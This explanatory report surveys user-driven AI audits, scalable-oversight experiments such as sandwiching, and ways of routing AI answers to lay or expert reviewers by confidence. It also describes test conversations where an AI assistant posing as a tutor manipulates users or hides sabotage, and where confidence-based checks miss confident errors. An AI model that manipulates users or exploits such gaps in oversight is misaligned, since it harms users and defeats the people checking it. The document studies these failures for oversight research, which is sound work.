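A toxicity filter produces a score, which is easy to compare with someone's opinion. Chatbots and image generators can produce almost anything, so users need more help deciding what to try. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools for this. One of them, MIRAGE, takes a single request and shows the images from different models side by side. A person who asks for "a nurse" might notice something odd in one model's pictures only after seeing another's.

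WeAudit guides users through an audit of an image generator, in which they explore requests, inspect the results, reflect on what might be harmful, and write a report. Other users discuss the report and help verify it before practitioners use it. In a trial lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports usable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations, but their interest is weaker evidence than a repaired product would be. Because the researchers tested WeAudit as a whole, the trial also doesn't show which steps mattered.

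Park and colleagues adapted this process for shopping chatbots and added AI assistants, calling the result Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC). One assistant suggests things to ask the chatbot, another points out possible failures, and a third drafts the report. The person decides what counts as a failure and what to submit. A fourth assistant combines the reports on a dashboard for practitioners.

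Seventy-one people tried the system with and without the assistants. With help, the share of their attempts that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions could narrow what people tried next, and people often accepted the assistants' verdicts and drafts with few changes. Matching reports may therefore repeat one model's verdict. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that people found more distinct faults, since ten attacks can expose the same one.

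The researchers then showed the results to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had covered. If a dashboard has 30 reports about diet pills and none about child car seats, the advice on car seats could be sound, or it could be that nobody asked for any. They also wanted the full conversation behind each failure, so they could repeat it after a fix, and some evidence that the AI assistants were themselves reliable.

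A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so repeating a conversation once may not show whether a reported fault is real. If a fault appears in one try out of seven, a practitioner would need about 20 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. A user's report may well be correct even if staff "could not reproduce" the fault in two attempts.

### Harms that only some people can see

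Practitioners can measure how often a filter removes a reclaimed slur, but they may be unable to tell from the text whether a removal was a mistake. People who use the word know more about that, though they don't all agree. When Lam and colleagues' participants considered a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected only to its use as an insult, while others thought nobody in their community should use it.

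Suppose a site removes 1,000 comments containing a reclaimed slur, and members of the community judge 900 of them friendly and 100 abusive. Allowing the word would restore the 900 friendly comments but also let through the 100 abusive ones. Even after practitioners have counted the comments and the community has judged what they mean, somebody has to decide which error is worse. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers should make such decisions deliberately and early. Developers can change the product, but they also have an interest in choosing the cheaper rule. A developer could reduce this problem by asking a panel from the affected community to choose the rule, and publishing the reasons and any dissent.

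Audit results depend on whom the developer asks. Practitioners often recruit through crowd-work sites, which may not produce the best results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which researchers designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i. Shen and colleagues add that crowd workers don't necessarily resemble a product's users and do the task outside their normal lives. A crowd worker in Ohio can compare two AI-written lessons on Hawaiian history for clarity but may not notice that both misuse a local term. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets communities run evaluations around their own questions. It collects people's real conversations with chatbots, what they were trying to do, and whether they thought it had worked. A user's belief that an answer worked still needs checking when the harm comes later, as the favourable ratings of the flattering GPT-4o showed.

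### Reports that nobody acts on

Reporting a fault to a company "often feels pointless", according to Stanford HAI's article. A company can benefit even from reports it ignores, because a feedback button makes it look responsive. The people who wrote those reports have then wasted their effort and may stop reporting faults.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some user audits led large technology companies to alter or abandon algorithms, or led lawmakers to propose new policies. Twitter later offered rewards for finding bias in its cropping model, and people without expertise in machine learning submitted some of the successful entries. But public pressure works best for faults that can be shown in a striking image, and the 2019 complaint about women's heads created no such pressure.

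Another option is to send reports somewhere the company doesn't control. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, describes a public version of the tool that passes reports to an independent database of AI vulnerabilities. A company can't quietly delete them there, and journalists or regulators can see which ones remain unanswered. But publishing a report doesn't force the company to fix the problem. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's decision to open its model to outsiders but said that companies also need internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

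Such a team would need the power to start a check and a duty to respond. For each distinct complaint, it could publish whether staff reproduced the fault, what they decided and who decided it. It should also keep the original examples and test related ones after each repair. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation software from assigning stereotyped genders to professions, and the following year users found the same fault in other languages.

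## Non-experts checking AI answers with AI help

User audits depend on people noticing faults themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about contract law often can't, because she doesn't already know the answer. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't judge reliably alone, usually by having an AI model assist them.

The experiments below reverse the roles in expert-led crowdsourcing. Lay people verify the AI's answers, and experts only supply the answer key that researchers use for scoring. The experiments compare AI-assisted lay people with the AI alone or with other lay people. None tests a workflow in which lay raters and expert reviewers work together.

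### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed testing such methods with an approach she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well the group did.

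Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been trained on so much text about illness that it could perhaps have given people better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them. A sandwiching experiment would test whether people without medical training could get good advice from it and tell that the advice was good. Doctors would check the result only at the end. She wanted researchers to practise while experts can still mark the answers, because nobody will be able to do so once a model is better than every expert. She thought a method that had worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, would have a good chance of still working then.

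One reader replied that people have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract can't judge the legal wording, and the reader expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that answers that merely look good to the people judging them are a major problem.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of this setup with an early Anthropic chat assistant. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a large collection of questions ranging from school subjects to professional exams. The other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes per question, too little to read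 the story, so they had to rely on the model.

Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, choosing from four options each time.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
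| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the model's best score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking the question, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. On the story task, they asked for quotations and searched for them in the text.

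The set-up made the task easier than real oversight, because the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question. They also excluded the best participant on each task, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the others averaged with the model, though on different questions. Choosing more knowledgeable people might therefore have raised accuracy more than giving the others an assistant did.

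Participants could also be confidently wrong. The four remaining participants' pooled answers to the exam questions reached the highest confidence level on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use, and they did not expect their results to justify using it on more capable systems.

### What the participants already knew

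Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data along with a repeat of the experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent the model fewer messages on average before correct answers (4.5) than before wrong ones (5.6). In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge if they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This combines human and AI judgements by confidence but involves little checking of the model.

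Long conversations may also just mean that the questions were hard. However, a rough calculation suggests that accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own could explain participants' whole gain. Suppose they knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest. With four options, an unassisted score of 57.2% means that k is about 0.43. If the model was right with probability m on the questions they didn't know, this strategy would give a score of k + (1 − k)m. With m at 0.572, this comes to 75.6%, and the actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people couldn't answer.

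By the same formula, people improve on the model alone by k(1 − m), the share of answers they know times the model's error rate. The gain shrinks as the model improves, even if people know as much as before.

| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy with a person who knows 43% of the answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

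If the model's remaining errors are all on questions that people can't answer either, there is no gain at all.

Participants may have done more real verification on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions. A participant can confirm what the model told her by looking up a quotation in the story, without prior knowledge.

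### Two experiments with harder questions

To limit the effect of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues asked about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. In their first experiment, 192 crowd workers from Prolific each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of every four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

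Participants fell short because they rejected too many correct answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model's replies during the chat supported the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from its replies. But their overall score implies that they also went against the model in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

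Some participants also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This brought no significant improvement overall. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then did their own research for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

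That group scored 73% and the other 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After roughly 1,700 hours of research, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. Experts judged only about 40% of the list's suggestions likely to help, which may be why the list failed.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confidence also rose among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, a wrong legal answer might cite three real rules and misapply a fourth. Someone who looks up the three and finds them accurate may trust the conclusion more.

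Ten other freelancers researched the same questions without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited these ten separately, and the group is too small for firm conclusions. But if seeing a model's answer leads people to the same verdicts, it also makes their mistakes more alike, which weakens the one-yes rule.

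In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues write that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested and reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They used two-choice questions and models from 2023. Other researchers have had better results with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, but they often compared debate with a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method beat simply showing human judges the answer a leading model actually preferred.

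A developer could try having people research the question before they see the model's answer. One of Bowman's participants reported that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed" to believe false answers. Neither experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested this order. Even in this order, people who expect the model to be right may still guess what it would answer.

### Testing whether a checker finds the real error

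People can also reach a correct verdict through bad checking. Someone who rejects a flawed solution because of a harmless third step gets the same credit as someone who finds the real mistake in the fifth. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides five datasets of long solutions in which the errors are known. They cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, with one dataset on law, surgery and Lojban.

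In the science dataset, experts, most of them with PhDs, revised wrong solutions drafted by GPT-4 so that the errors would fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. In the dataset on law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of the AI-written arguments and explained what was wrong.

Researchers test a weaker checker, such as a lay person or a less capable model, by asking whether a solution is sound and, if not, what the error is. They compare the answers with experts' notes, then repeat the test with a stronger model helping the checker. If the help improves the verdicts but not the explanations of the errors, the checker has probably become more suspicious without getting better at finding errors.

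So far, the researchers have used the datasets to test models, not lay people. In a longer version from 2025, Recchia and colleagues also report how experts did on the test.

| What the experts checked | Correct verdicts | Flawed items where they named the known error |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 90% | 59% |
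| Sentences about Lojban | 92% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 91% | 85% |

A language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, so some of the gap between the columns may come from differences in wording. In the hardest task, programmers checked arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. They named the known problem only 26% of the time.

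The medical figures come from a single clinician, who accepted 92% of the sound solutions but also 56% of the flawed ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and nearly all the models they tested did better than the clinician. A developer who sends the answers lay people doubt to one doctor can't assume the doctor will recognise a plausible error.

The answer key also leaves out disputed faults. In the dataset on law, surgery and Lojban, only one expert objected to each of 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%). The researchers did not score those sentences, so a lay person who noticed the same fault as the expert would get no credit for it.

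### Where people still catch models

Lay people are at a disadvantage in law and medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead consists of questions that are easy for people and that at least one model had got wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants.

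The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four variants in a group right four times in a row, they succeeded on 86% of groups on average. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects.

People were not more accurate than the models overall. Working without tools, they answered about 91% of the questions correctly, typically in a minute or two per question. Each person tried only one variant from a group. But in a larger pool of draft questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics, while the models did the reverse.

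These differences make a person useful as a second check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions with 97% accuracy, and a person who is right 91% of the time answers them independently. The model makes 30 errors. The person answers about 27 of those questions correctly, but also disagrees with about 87 of the model's correct answers. Someone then has to recheck roughly 115 disagreements, and the model will be right in three quarters of them. If each question and each recheck takes a minute, the work takes about 19 hours. At $15 an hour, that costs around $10 per error found, compared with the $1,040 estimated earlier for an expert to confirm one rare objection.

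This calculation assumes that she answers before seeing what the model wrote. Kelly and colleagues had people solve the questions themselves, and checking a model's answers may be harder. In 40% of the cases they examined where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A person who reads "five mugs" and glances at the picture may well miss such an error, as crowd workers in an earlier experiment missed obvious factual errors. The researchers also chose questions that had already caused models to fail. Models will make fewer errors on ordinary pictures, so people will have to check more answers to find each one.

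A panel of other models would miss some of these errors. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Longer reasoning also helped much less with vision than with mathematics. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised the share of groups it answered without a mistake by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only three in vision.

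But newer models are catching up. On the same strict measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on vision and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2.

### Knowledge that a better model still lacks

General knowledge is becoming less useful for checking AI answers. Careful inspection still helps, but may not for much longer. A person's knowledge of her own circumstances should stay useful, because even a more capable model won't have that information unless someone has supplied it or written it down. For example, a patient knows that the last bus leaves before her appointment ends. A business owner who can't judge the legal wording of her contract can still see that it requires deliveries on a day when her shop is closed.

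None of these experiments measured that kind of knowledge, because the researchers had an answer key for every question. Researchers could measure it by asking people to bring questions from their own lives and write down the relevant facts before reading the model's answer. Each person would then mark where the answer conflicts with those facts, and an expert would decide whether correcting the conflict changes the advice.

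## Deciding who checks which answer: routing by confidence and ruling answers out

An expert who must settle every conflict that lay raters report will soon run out of time, so someone must choose which answers she sees. One method is to send people only the answers an AI rater is unsure about. Another is to ask each specialist only whether one specific option is wrong. Most of the studies below combine AI with either lay raters or experts. Only one, a 2019 simulation, divides the work between lay raters and experts.

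### When a check is worth its price

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of a human review against the cost of a missed error. Suppose an expert charges $125 an hour, checks ten answers in that time and catches every error. Each check costs $12.50. If a missed error costs $500, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2.5%. If a missed error costs $25, the chance must be above 50%.

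It is hard to estimate how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The study measured harm by how many customers a business would lose. By that measure, bad medical advice would count as harmless if the person who followed it kept using the chatbot.

To estimate the chance of an error, a project needs some sign of which items are hard. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) trained models to predict which sentences in medical texts people would find hard to label. In simulations, sending the hard sentences to experts and the rest to crowd workers gave better results than giving experts a random selection, and much better than using the crowd alone. More recent studies often use the AI's own confidence.

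### Routing by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

The AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs judged a sentence accurate, the confidence was 60%.

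When confidence was above 62%, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of several lay raters from Prolific.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Lay raters alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with lay raters for the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Lay raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hardest for it. Using their verdicts instead of the AI's on those sentences, 15% of the total, gave about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

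This method can't catch confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences the combined method never sent to a person. To estimate how common such errors are, a project also needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts. A sample of 200 would have contained about 15 errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a related design in which an LLM judge scores everything, people score a subsample, and a formula determines how many human scores the study needs.

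### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help lay raters with the uncertain sentences by showing separate groups different parts of its work. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

When the AI's verdict was correct, seeing the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence made little difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm largely cancelled out the benefit.

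Suppose a rater is checking the sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C." One quotation gives the amount in 100 grams of strawberries, and another gives the amount an adult needs each day, so she can compare the two figures herself. If she sees the word "accurate" first, she may only look for reasons to agree, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers seem to have done.

In a further experiment, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. Using the majority verdict on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice probably accounts for some of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters averaged 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full output, including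 its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers should therefore keep testing an aid as raters gain experience.

### Confident errors on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence routing on a much wider range of tasks, including science questions, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The study used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay raters. On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the lay majority 49.9%. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more questions than the model alone. The study was too small to tell such a gain from chance.

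Lay raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its errors.

People and the model differed more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they made. In one set of conversations, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to make the user do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. People tended to notice the social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. In another set, people recognised signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model detected sabotage hidden in routine work. A developer could therefore try routing conversations by type of risk, for instance by sending people any in which an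 assistant presses a user to act, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

They tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the improvement was significant only where the model was already right. In the other method, the model split each question into smaller tasks and passed the uncertain ones to people, which got every question wrong on the deception tasks. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced tasks about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A person who sees only the parts an AI has selected can't easily notice that the main question is missing.

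### Experts who regrade everything

A system that selects the right answers for review saves time only if the reviewer keeps to the selection. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading university work in psychology or computer science. An AI system had graded 82 answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check its grades, or about 15 seconds per answer.

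Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they later judged inefficient. One psychologist knew the task was to oversee the AI, but said the pages looked like an exam and "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". Six of the 12 were computer science students aged 20 to 23, so people can form this habit without a long career.

Besides habit, participants regraded because they received all the answers without confidence scores to help them choose which to check, and because some felt responsible for every student's grade. Regrading also has an advantage, because a reviewer who decides on a grade before seeing the AI's can't be swayed by it. But a reviewer who needs two minutes per answer can regrade only ten in the time available. If she picks them at random, she will see about one in eight of the AI's errors.

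Participants suggested starting with the AI's least confident grades, unusual answers, or students just below the pass mark. Checking students just below the pass mark prevents unfair failures but won't reveal grades that are too generous. One participant who had looked for generous grades felt bad about taking points away. A university that wants to correct both kinds of error can't let its reviewers alone decide which answers to check.

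The groups also designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it prompted them to grade every answer. One of these two separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues did not test these designs or report how many of the AI's errors participants found.

The same habit could erase the savings from a workflow in which lay raters flag answers for an expert. In the earlier budget example, having the expert reread all 320 answers would cost $4,000, compared with $500 for the roughly 40 that the crowd flagged. She would be less likely to reread everything if she received only the flagged passages, each with the rater's objection.

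### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart but not know what causes them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama use such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

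Suppose each question has K options, only one of them correct, and the AI picks the correct one with probability A. For each question, a specialist rules out one wrong option, and all K − 1 wrong options are equally likely to be the one she rules out. If the AI is right, she never rules out its answer. If it is wrong, she rules out its answer with probability 1/(K − 1). So the share of questions on which she rules out the AI's answer, h, is

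h = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

With four options and h = 0.10, the specialists expose 100 of the AI's errors in 1,000 questions. Multiplying by three gives the total of 300 errors, so the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Nobody has to supply a correct answer for this calculation.

Multiplying also magnifies chance variation. To match the precision of an estimate from full answers, this one needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, or about 3.9 times as many here. The number rises steeply when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. In one test, a model had to use companies' financial reports to choose each company's industry from 16 options, and it was right about 22% of the time. Matching the precision of one full answer would take roughly 65 labels that each rule out one option.

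Yin and colleagues propose having one specialist for each answer option. Software picks a specialist at random and asks whether her option is correct. A no rules out that option, while a yes gives the full answer. With four options, 1,000 questions would produce about 250 yeses and 750 noes. At 70% accuracy, the yeses would contribute slightly more to the precision of the estimate than the noes, so it makes sense to combine the two.

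The labels for these tests came from existing answer keys, not from real specialists. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full key. On a broader set of exam questions with more options, the average was also close, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12 percentage points. These tests support the formula but don't show how well real specialists would follow the procedure. For example, a cardiologist might be unsure, or the patient might have a disease that belongs to two fields.

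### Whether lay objections could be random draws

Lay people can often rule out a wrong option more reliably than they can name the right one. For *CLImage* (2023), crowd workers chose a label that did not fit a picture. According to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), each worker saw four random labels, and about 4% of the choices on a ten-category set were wrong. The comparison in *CLImage* implies that workers were wrong about 18% of the time when they had to name the right category.

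Even a 4% error rate matters, because when specialists or raters rule out a correct option, they often count a correct AI answer as an error. In the four-option example, that error rate would lower the estimated accuracy from 70% to about 63%.

The workers' choices also depended on what the picture showed, so they were not random. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) give a likely reason in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*. Someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs will tend to rule out "monkey" when shown a meerkat. Yu and colleagues propose estimating such tendencies and correcting for them when training a model.

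Lay raters' objections to AI answers would probably be less random. The invented example below uses the same 1,000 questions and an AI that is always 70% accurate.

| Which wrong option raters rule out | Times it is the AI's answer | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 100 | 70% |
| Usually the most absurd one | 30 | 91% |
| The AI's answer whenever they notice it is wrong | 200 | 40% |

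Raters in the second row make the AI look better than it is, because its mistakes are usually plausible. Those in the third row do exactly what is needed when the goal is to find faults, but they make the AI look much worse than it is.

Software could come closer to a random draw by hiding the AI's answer, picking an option itself and asking the rater whether that option is wrong. But the rater would have to be able to judge any option that came up. A patient can rule out an evening appointment because she knows when the last bus leaves, but she may not know whether a drug is suitable. If she skips the options she can't judge, the rest are no longer a random selection. Many objections are also to answers that weren't chosen from a list, such as a cold reply to a grieving person. Lay objections can still lead an expert to faults, but this formula can't turn them into an accuracy score.

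### More answers or more raters

A project with money for 1,000 ratings can have 1,000 answers rated once each, or 50 answers rated by 20 people each. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to judging a restaurant by asking either 1,000 diners to try one meal each or 20 diners to try the same 50 meals.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied how to balance rating more items against collecting more ratings per item. It simulated ratings based on real datasets, on subjects such as offensive comments and chatbot safety, to find the balance that most reliably showed which of two models was closer to human opinion. If only the majority opinion on each item mattered, one or two ratings per item usually worked best. Capturing the whole range of opinion generally required more than ten raters per item, though 1,000 ratings in total were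 enough for every dataset on at least one measure.

On the chatbot safety data, the design that captured the range of opinion with the fewest ratings used 500, with 80 for each conversation, so it covered only about six conversations. So few can be enough in the simulation because the worse model differs somewhat from human opinion on every item. A real chatbot might fail on only one answer in 20, and a sample of six answers would then include no failures about 74% of the time.

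Other results depend on what the researchers measured. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found advantages in collecting as many as 100 ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two on half as many documents, but did not try larger groups. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for individual raters' habits increases the number of ratings a project needs. For example, 360 ratings from a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 are not 360 independent opinions.

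None of these studies measured how many rare faults a crowd finds, but the earlier budget example gives a rough idea. There, raters who caught 60% of the faults checked 320 answers once each and flagged about ten faults. With the same budget, if three people read each answer and the one-yes rule applies, they cover only 107 answers and flag about five of the five or six faults in them.

A second or third rater per answer is more useful when the number of answers is fixed. If a clinic has only 107 answers to check before it releases a chatbot, one rater per answer would flag about three of the faults, and three raters would flag about five. The satellite search similarly covered a fixed area with a single target. A chatbot already in public use produces far more answers than a crowd can read, so lay raters will usually find more faults if they each read different answers.
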